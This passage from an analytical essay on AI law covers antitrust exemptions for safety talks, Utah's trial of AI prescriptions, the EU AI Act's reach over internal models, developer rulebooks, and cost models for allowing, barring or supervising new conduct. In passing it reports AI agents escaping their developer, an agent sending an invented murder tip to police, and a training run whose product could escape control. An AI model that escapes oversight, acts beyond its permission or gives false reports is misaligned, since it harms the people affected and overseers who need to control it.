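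Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many welcomed guidance. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that new technology would soon make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third thought the companies had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI development in advance.

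Guidance that agencies can easily withdraw gives companies little to rely on. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that they offered no replacement, though the agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance. A more serious problem is that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. A letter from the Justice Department might have influenced the judge in the September lawsuit, but it could not have prevented the suit. The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for talks about testing or security, which few customers would sue over, but an agreement to slow down would need a statute to be legally safe.

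The other objection is capture, meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though it also proposes a way to organise safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar suspicion in the administration. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because the big companies created the rules themselves.

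A slowdown would help whichever company is ahead, but a company that sincerely feared the technology would want both regulation and permission to cooperate. Officials could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by approving talks only on named subjects, publishing any agreements the companies reach, and letting smaller developers take part.

### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Antitrust guidance tells companies how an agency reads the law, but Utah officials can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company. They do this through the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most state rules are older than AI, so they can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. The agency that regulates the field must sign each agreement. An agreement lasts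 at most twelve months, with up to two extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

In autumn 2026 Nolla Health, an AI healthcare company, began a trial in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and cannot treat severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

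1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The office describes checks that loosen as the trial proceeds. In the first stage, two physicians approve each prescription and must agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time before the company can advance. The last stage requires only a monthly audit of at least a tenth of the prescriptions. The trial ends on 5 October 2027.

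A trial this small cannot rule out rare harms. If none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about six in a thousand, because the usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is three divided by the number of patients. That risk is probably acceptable for acne creams. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

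The main criticism came from doctors and concerned an earlier trial in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. In a letter of 20 April signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said that other physicians had reviewed the plan, a physician still approved every renewal, and the legislature had given them a mandate to run such trials.

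The officials had the better legal argument, because elected legislators had authorised the office and the board's role is advisory. But the board's complaint about expertise was fair, and the office seems to have accepted part of it. A working group from the board now discusses proposals with the office. The office also tightened Doctronic's terms. The AI must now complete 250 renewals within each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total.

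Companies remain liable for injuries during a trial and must carry insurance or insure themselves. Utah's officials cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla trial raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Who settles an unclear American statute

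Until 2024, the FDA's answer to Gerke's question would have carried great weight in court. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court held that if a statute was silent or ambiguous on a point, judges should accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. Agencies could therefore usually fill the gaps a statute left.

The court abandoned this approach in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A fisheries agency had required herring boats to pay for the observers they carried. The statute let the agency require observers but did not specify who would pay them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities", and that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's opinion persuasive, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency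 discretion. If the FDA and Nolla disagreed about the meaning of "device", a judge would now choose the better reading, even if the FDA's was reasonable.

When the Supreme Court heard *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan said that Congress cannot see even a week ahead on AI, so any AI law will have gaps, and Congress would probably want experts rather than judges to fill them. Agencies do know more about technology than judges, and they act faster. But deference to agencies also made the law unstable, because each administration could reverse the last one's reading. Between 2015 and 2024, the Federal Communications Commission reversed itself three times on whether internet providers are telecommunications carriers. In January 2025 a federal appeals court cited *Loper Bright* and settled the question itself. A court's reading is harder to reverse than an agency's. If Congress wants an agency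 to keep an AI statute up to date, it must now say so clearly.

### The EU AI Act and models that never leave the company

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 expressly allows the Commission to issue guidelines, approve codes of practice and amend some of the technical criteria. For example, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

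Lower rules of this kind can clarify the Act's terms but cannot extend its scope, and it is disputed whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Such models can do damage before release, as OpenAI's escaped agents did in July. But most of the duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model "on the market", which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers arguably does not supply it to anyone. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

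The legislators addressed internal use only in the preamble. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses do count. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission gave the use of a model for internal processes that are essential to a product, or that affect people's rights, as an example of placing a model on the market. A company that had an unreleased model write the code for its chatbot might therefore come under the Act.

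Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined both readings in a 2025 memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. He found four ways to read the Act's scope as covering internal use, and treated the exceptions for research and testing as the main obstacles. Supporters of a broad reading can also cite Article 55, which requires companies to assess systemic risks from the development of their models as well as from their sale. Opponents can answer that this duty applies only to a company that already counts as a provider, and that status depends on placing a model on the market.

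The broad reading seems right for a model that helps run a product Europeans use, and for developing a model that a company later releases in Europe. It is much weaker for a model that a San Francisco company uses only for its own experiments. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers that case more directly, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

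Critics of the Commission's method object that officials and invited experts, lobbied by well-funded companies, write rules that matter as much as the statute. About a thousand people took part in drafting the 2025 code of practice, and AI companies could afford more lawyers than anyone else. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Defenders can reply that Parliament delegated this work openly, and that a company that doesn't sign the code must still show that it complies with the Act. The EU's Court of Justice can also reject the Commission's guidelines on what the Act means.

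### The rules that developers write for their own models

Developers can act faster than any regulator because they can change how a model behaves without asking anyone. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and judgment it wants the model to have. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It relies mostly on the model's judgment, partly because rules fail to anticipate every situation, which is the same reason Hart gave for the open texture of law.

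The constitution addresses gaps in the law most directly in its discussion of power. Anthropic wrote that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power or to anticipate AI systems that act in the world. Claude may therefore consider what checks and balances are for, such as keeping powerful people accountable, even where no law requires it. The company reasoned that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, so it wants Claude to refuse to help them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. In unclear situations, Claude should generally raise concerns or decline rather than take dramatic action of its own.

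If a police department asked Claude to combine purchased location records into a profile of everyone in a city, the request might well be lawful in the United States, but Claude would have reason to refuse under the constitution Anthropic wrote for it. This protection is limited because the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

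OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024. It relies more on a ranking of instructions, in which OpenAI's rules override those of a business using the model, which usually override the user's. The model must not do anything illegal. Later versions add that, before a long task, an agent should agree with the user on what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it should stop to ask. A model that reliably followed such a rule would not have sent an invented murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

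Models do not follow their rules reliably, as the incidents with Claude showed. Companies can also abandon their rules, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Nobody elected these companies to decide what a model used by hundreds of millions of people should refuse. OpenAI has tried to address this last objection by asking about a thousand people how its models should behave and revising some of the rules. Anthropic conceded in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

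A survey is a weak substitute for an election, but someone has to decide how a model behaves where the law gives no answer, and a published rule is better than a secret one. Critics can compare the rule with what the model does, and the FTC can sue a company that deceives customers about its product. The larger weakness is that each developer's rules bind only its own models, as the Pentagon showed when it turned to OpenAI.

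### Whether law can control AI at all

Veitch (2025), a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that people expect far too much of legal regulation. He thinks companies first use the law to build powerful systems, for example by scraping copyrighted work that they say they may lawfully use. The systems then acquire abilities that legal categories don't fit. He sums this up as "legal first, a-legal later". "A-legal" is the legal theorist Hans Lindahl's term for an act that cannot be classified as either legal or illegal.

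His main reason is that law works by giving people reasons to behave, chiefly the threat of sanctions. He compares applying legal norms to an AI agent to reading a criminal statute to a horse, since the agent has no legal personality and nobody can imprison it or appeal to its loyalty. He concludes that authoritarian governments will find AI agents as hard to control as democracies do.

But horses are subject to a good deal of effective law, all of it addressed to their owners. Similarly, a legislature does not have to motivate a model if it can enforce rules against the company that trains it, the customer who runs it and the data centre that houses it. Veitch's argument is stronger where no keeper can be identified. He cites research on agents that run on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) and manage their own money. His argument is also stronger for published model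 weights that anyone can run.

Veitch also argues that the law often protects the powerful from accountability, as when English law for centuries let a husband rape his wife without punishment. The history of that rule is less hopeless than he suggests, because the judges of the House of Lords abolished it in 1991, three years before Parliament did. He doubts that AI will see a similar change, since he thinks it would mean giving up basic features of modern law such as property and rights. That seems exaggerated, because governments have regulated aircraft and medicines without giving up either. He makes a stronger point about the EU's AI Act, which excludes military, defence and national security uses. The Commission cannot remove that exclusion with guidelines, so regulating military AI in the EU is left to national governments, which also buy it.

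## How the best default depends on the cost of being wrong

When the law gives no answer, judges, officials and AI developers have to decide how to treat new conduct before anyone knows how it will turn out. They will sometimes make mistakes, either by allowing harmful conduct or by blocking conduct that would have done some good. A simple calculation shows which mistake is worse in a given case.

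### Two ways to be wrong

Let *p* be the probability that some unregulated conduct is harmful. Let *H* be the harm it does if the law allows it and it is harmful, and *B* the benefit people lose if the law bars it and it would have been harmless. *H* and *B* have to be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. Allowing the conduct costs *pH* on average. Barring it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, because a ban loses the benefit only if the conduct was harmless. Allowing is therefore better when

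*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose the probability of harm, *p*, is 0.05, the benefit lost by barring harmless conduct, *B*, is 10, and the harm from allowing harmful conduct, *H*, is 1,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 from allowing the conduct and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from barring it. A ban is the better default, even though the conduct is 95 per cent likely to be harmless, because *p* is above the threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*), which is about 0.01. If *H* were only 10, the threshold would be 0.5, and it would make sense to allow anything more likely to be harmless than harmful. People who favour freedom and people who favour precaution can therefore both be right, if they have different values of *H* in mind.

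A regulator can also permit the conduct under supervision, as Utah does with AI prescriptions. Suppose supervision costs 2 and prevents 90 per cent of the harm, or 45 on average. The remaining harm averages 5, so the total is 7, which is less than either alternative. The American judge Learned Hand used similar reasoning in 1947 when he defined carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

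If *B* and *H* stay the same and only *p* changes, each option wins once:

| *p* | Allow | Bar | Supervise | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.99 | 2.1 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 50 | 9.5 | 7 | Supervise |
| 0.10 | 100 | 9 | 12 | Bar |

Supervision has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.2 and 7 per cent, but only if it works well. At 5 per cent, it must prevent more than 85 per cent of the harm to beat a ban. If it prevented half, the expected loss would be 27. Utah can measure how much harm supervision prevents fairly easily, because physicians check what the AI prescribes. Nobody can yet say how much an outside inspector would reduce the risk of a frontier training run.

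### Harm that cannot be undone

The model assumes that a regulator chooses only once. In practice, a government can lift a ban next year, but it cannot recall an AI model whose weights a company has published. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this asymmetry for land that a developer might build on, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) restated their argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, using two periods, with the decision-maker learning the truth between them.

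Suppose *p* is still 0.05 and *B* is still 10, but *H* is only 100. Allowing the conduct now has an expected loss of 5 and barring it has an expected loss of 9.5, so allowing it is better under the simple model. Suppose also that a benefit of 1 comes in the first year and 9 in the second, that the harm is irreversible once the conduct starts, and that everyone will know by the end of the first year whether the conduct is harmful.

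- Starting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average.
- Starting in the second year, whatever the evidence shows, is worth 0.95 × 9 − 5 = 3.55.
- Waiting a year and then starting only if the conduct is harmless is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

An official who replaces the uncertain future with its average compares 4.5 with 3.55 and starts now. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have reasoned this way. An official who expects to learn something compares 4.5 with 8.55 and waits. The difference between 8.55 and 3.55 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Write *D* for the value of going ahead in the second year, which is 9 if the conduct is harmless and −100 if it is not, and E for an average. The quasi-option value is then

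E[max(*D*, 0)] − max(E[*D*], 0).

The value of seeing the evidence before choosing is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing it does at least as well on average as someone who has to choose beforehand.

Waiting is useful only if people learn from it and can still choose afterwards. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land in their example. Researchers learned much of what they know about AI by building and testing models, so a complete halt to development would slow the learning meant to justify it.

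Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both ways of learning in one model. They recommend a cap on how fast a firm may scale up a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose with the information it has. The firm may know more, but it also gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. If such a firm still chooses to go slower than the cap, society is better off too, so the regulator doesn't need to find out what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives the best worst-case result whatever the firm knows, and that it is the only such rule a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a similar result for a tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments, which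 they compare to regulatory trials like Utah's.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not advocate a halt. In June 2026 they thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They do not say who should set the limit or how to enforce it.

Irreversibility also counts against bans. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. For example, a patient may die while regulators hold back a useful medical AI. Trials don't always keep options open either. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier research that deciding in stages does so only if the possible loss is limited and someone can really decide later whether to continue. Utah's acne trial meets both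 conditions, but a training run whose product might escape control meets neither, even if its developers call it an experiment.

### Risks nobody can measure

The numbers so far are invented, and nobody has real ones for frontier AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes two kinds of uncertainty. In one, people can list what might happen but cannot assign probabilities. In the other, deeper kind, they cannot even think of everything that might happen, and the paper puts frontier AI in this category.

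Officials can still make a reasonable choice without knowing *p*. One method is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this method to decide what an AI company should commit to when it doesn't know how productive safety research will be, testing each commitment against a baseline and twelve other possible states of the world.

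To apply the method to the table above, suppose officials know only that *p* is either 0.001 or 0.10. If they allow the conduct and *p* is 0.10, the loss is 100, compared with 9 under a ban, so the regret is 91. If they ban it and *p* is 0.001, the regret is about 9. Supervision does not have the lowest loss in either case, but its regret is never more than 3.

This is a good argument for supervised permission, but it is easy to overturn. If officials add the possibility that *p* is 0.5, supervision costs 52 in that case and a ban costs 5, and a ban then has the smallest worst-case regret. The result depends on which values of *p* officials take seriously, so people who disagree about probabilities may end up disagreeing about which values to include.

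### Costs that fall on other people

The model also adds up everyone's costs as if one person bore them all. If a company expects to bear a hundredth of the harm, its average cost of going ahead without supervision is 0.5, while society's is 50. Supervision would cost the company about 2, so even a company that isn't reckless would go ahead without it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that race for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. Each wants to arrive first and bears only part of the danger its speed adds, so in the main scenario they rush through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch that stage to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's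 scenario rather than estimating it, and assumes that the danger ends when the stage does, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

Gan's model also suggests that lawsuits can solve only part of the problem, because damages make a company count the harm it causes to others but don't reduce its wish to arrive first. The race to be first accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk in the main scenario, and 44 per cent when the starting probability is 25 per cent. The rest comes from companies not counting the harm to others. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed. If only one company slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company.

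On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, though the audits could make development somewhat safer.

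The usual objection to one country's restraint is that a rival will build the system anyway. If so, the rival's system poses roughly the same danger whether the first country allows, bars or supervises its own, so the ranking of those options hardly changes. The objection is strong only if the rival would build the system *because* the first country held back, or if losing the race would itself be dangerous. Governments that make this argument seldom say which they mean.

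### Defaults that make the better-informed party speak

In 1989 the American law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that the better-informed party dislikes, instead of following the conventional approach of supplying the term most parties would have wanted. The unwelcome term gives the better-informed party a reason to reveal what it knows and negotiate a different one.

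One example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, which kept the mill idle for several extra days. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because it found that the carrier had not known the mill depended on the shaft. Only the miller knew how much a delay would cost. Since the law leaves that loss with the miller unless he speaks up, he has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

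The same idea could help with AI agents. When a company's agent causes damage, a court or legislature might presume the company was careless unless it kept records of what the agent did and disclosed them promptly. Companies that keep and disclose such records now risk creating evidence against themselves, but under this presumption they would risk more by staying silent. The presumption would suit only civil claims, because criminal courts cannot presume guilt.

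People harmed by a new technology usually have no contract with its makers, so the parties cannot simply negotiate around a bad default and need a legislature to change it. Elhauge's *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002) extended the argument to unclear statutes. He argued that if judges cannot tell what the legislature would want, they should sometimes choose the reading that is more likely to make it respond. His *Statutory Default Rules* (2008) gives the example of the 2006 Supreme Court decision in favour of a detainee at Guantánamo. A ruling against the detainees would probably have stood because they had no political influence, whereas the government had plenty, and Congress soon passed a statute overriding the decision.

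Elhauge allows this method only when the legislature is much more likely to correct one reading than the other. The method also reveals what a legislature wants without protecting anybody, as happened with the detainees. But legislators must at least vote openly to override a reading.

Legislators can use a statute to press an agency to act. *Statutory Hammers* (2026), by Brad Lipton of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, recommends strict default rules that take effect if an agency fails to act in time. Congress did this in 1984, when it banned burying untreated hazardous waste from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then. The industry therefore wanted the standards, and the agency largely kept to the schedule. A similar statute could ban AI training runs above a certain size from a fixed date unless an agency had adopted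 safety rules for them.

### Who gains from delay

Under Elhauge's condition, it matters which side can get a legislature to act. Agencies that buy location records and the brokers who sell them benefit when the law doesn't address these sales. Most of the people in the records don't know they are in them. In the US Senate, forty-one of the hundred members can usually block a bill, so a side that likes the present default needs far fewer allies than one that wants to change it.

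Well-informed parties, including AI companies, sometimes ask for a rule themselves. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), it appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Companies perhaps ask for rules because they dislike uncertainty and would like to write the first draft. That possibility is a reason not to let them choose the default that applies in the meantime, though not a reason to reject their proposals.

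Governments can also benefit when the law is silent. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the Trump administration, argues that the president already controls the release of frontier models through something close to a licensing system, without explicit authority from Congress. Its view is partisan, but the secrecy it complains of is real. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies are unhappy that they cannot see the voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting with the leading companies in August. An administration that can set terms informally has less reason to ask Congress for a statute that would also bind the administration.

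### The four views and three AI questions

| | AI analysis of purchased records | An agent's uninstructed act | Training a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What no rule forbids is allowed | Agencies continue until Congress or a court stops them | The victim recovers nothing unless a rule clearly applies | Companies may train it |
| A court must find an answer | A judge decides whether the need for a warrant extends to purchases | A judge applies the nearest rule, usually negligence | A judge applies nuisance or the duty to prevent harm, and has to estimate the risk |
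| A court may say there is no answer | Congress gets the question back while the purchases continue | The victim goes without a ruling | Governments get the question back while the training continues |
| Silence calls for restraint | Agencies wait for a statute | Companies keep agents away from other people's systems until there are rules | Developers train it under supervision or not at all |
| Best fit | Restraint | A court must find an answer | Restraint, through supervised permission if it works well enough |

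Restraint is the better default for purchased records because the agency knows what it buys and can ask Congress for authority, while the people in the records don't have that knowledge or that power. A ban on analysing a whole population's movements would also hinder police less than it seems to, since they could still get a warrant for a named suspect, and a statute could make an exception for emergencies such as a kidnapping. The agency would lose leads that only bulk analysis can find, but it could argue to Congress that it needs them. The ordinary rule that governments need a legal basis to act would also require restraint if American courts applied it to purchases.

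For an agent's uninstructed act, the best default is for a court to apply existing law. By the time a court hears the case, the harm has happened, so nobody has to guess at *p*. Money can make up for a lost job or a damaged server, and having to pay makes the company take that harm into account before it runs the next agent. Keeping all agents off other people's systems would prevent a great deal of useful work in order to avoid mostly modest damage. This reasoning does not hold for an agent able to shut down a hospital, because damages awarded afterwards would not be enough.

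Damages are no use after a catastrophe, so any decision about training a dangerous system has to come beforehand. The developers know most about the danger but bear only part of it, which is a reason to require them all, under the same rule, to satisfy an outside inspector before they start. Whether that is strict enough depends on the possible harm and benefit, and on how much of the harm supervision prevents. If *H* is 10,000 and *p* is still 0.05, the expected loss is 52 under supervision that prevents 90 per cent of the harm and 9.5 under a ban. Supervision would have to prevent more than 98.5 per cent to do better than the ban. But if the system might cure diseases and *B* is 100, the expected loss under a ban rises to 95, and the same supervision is the better choice.
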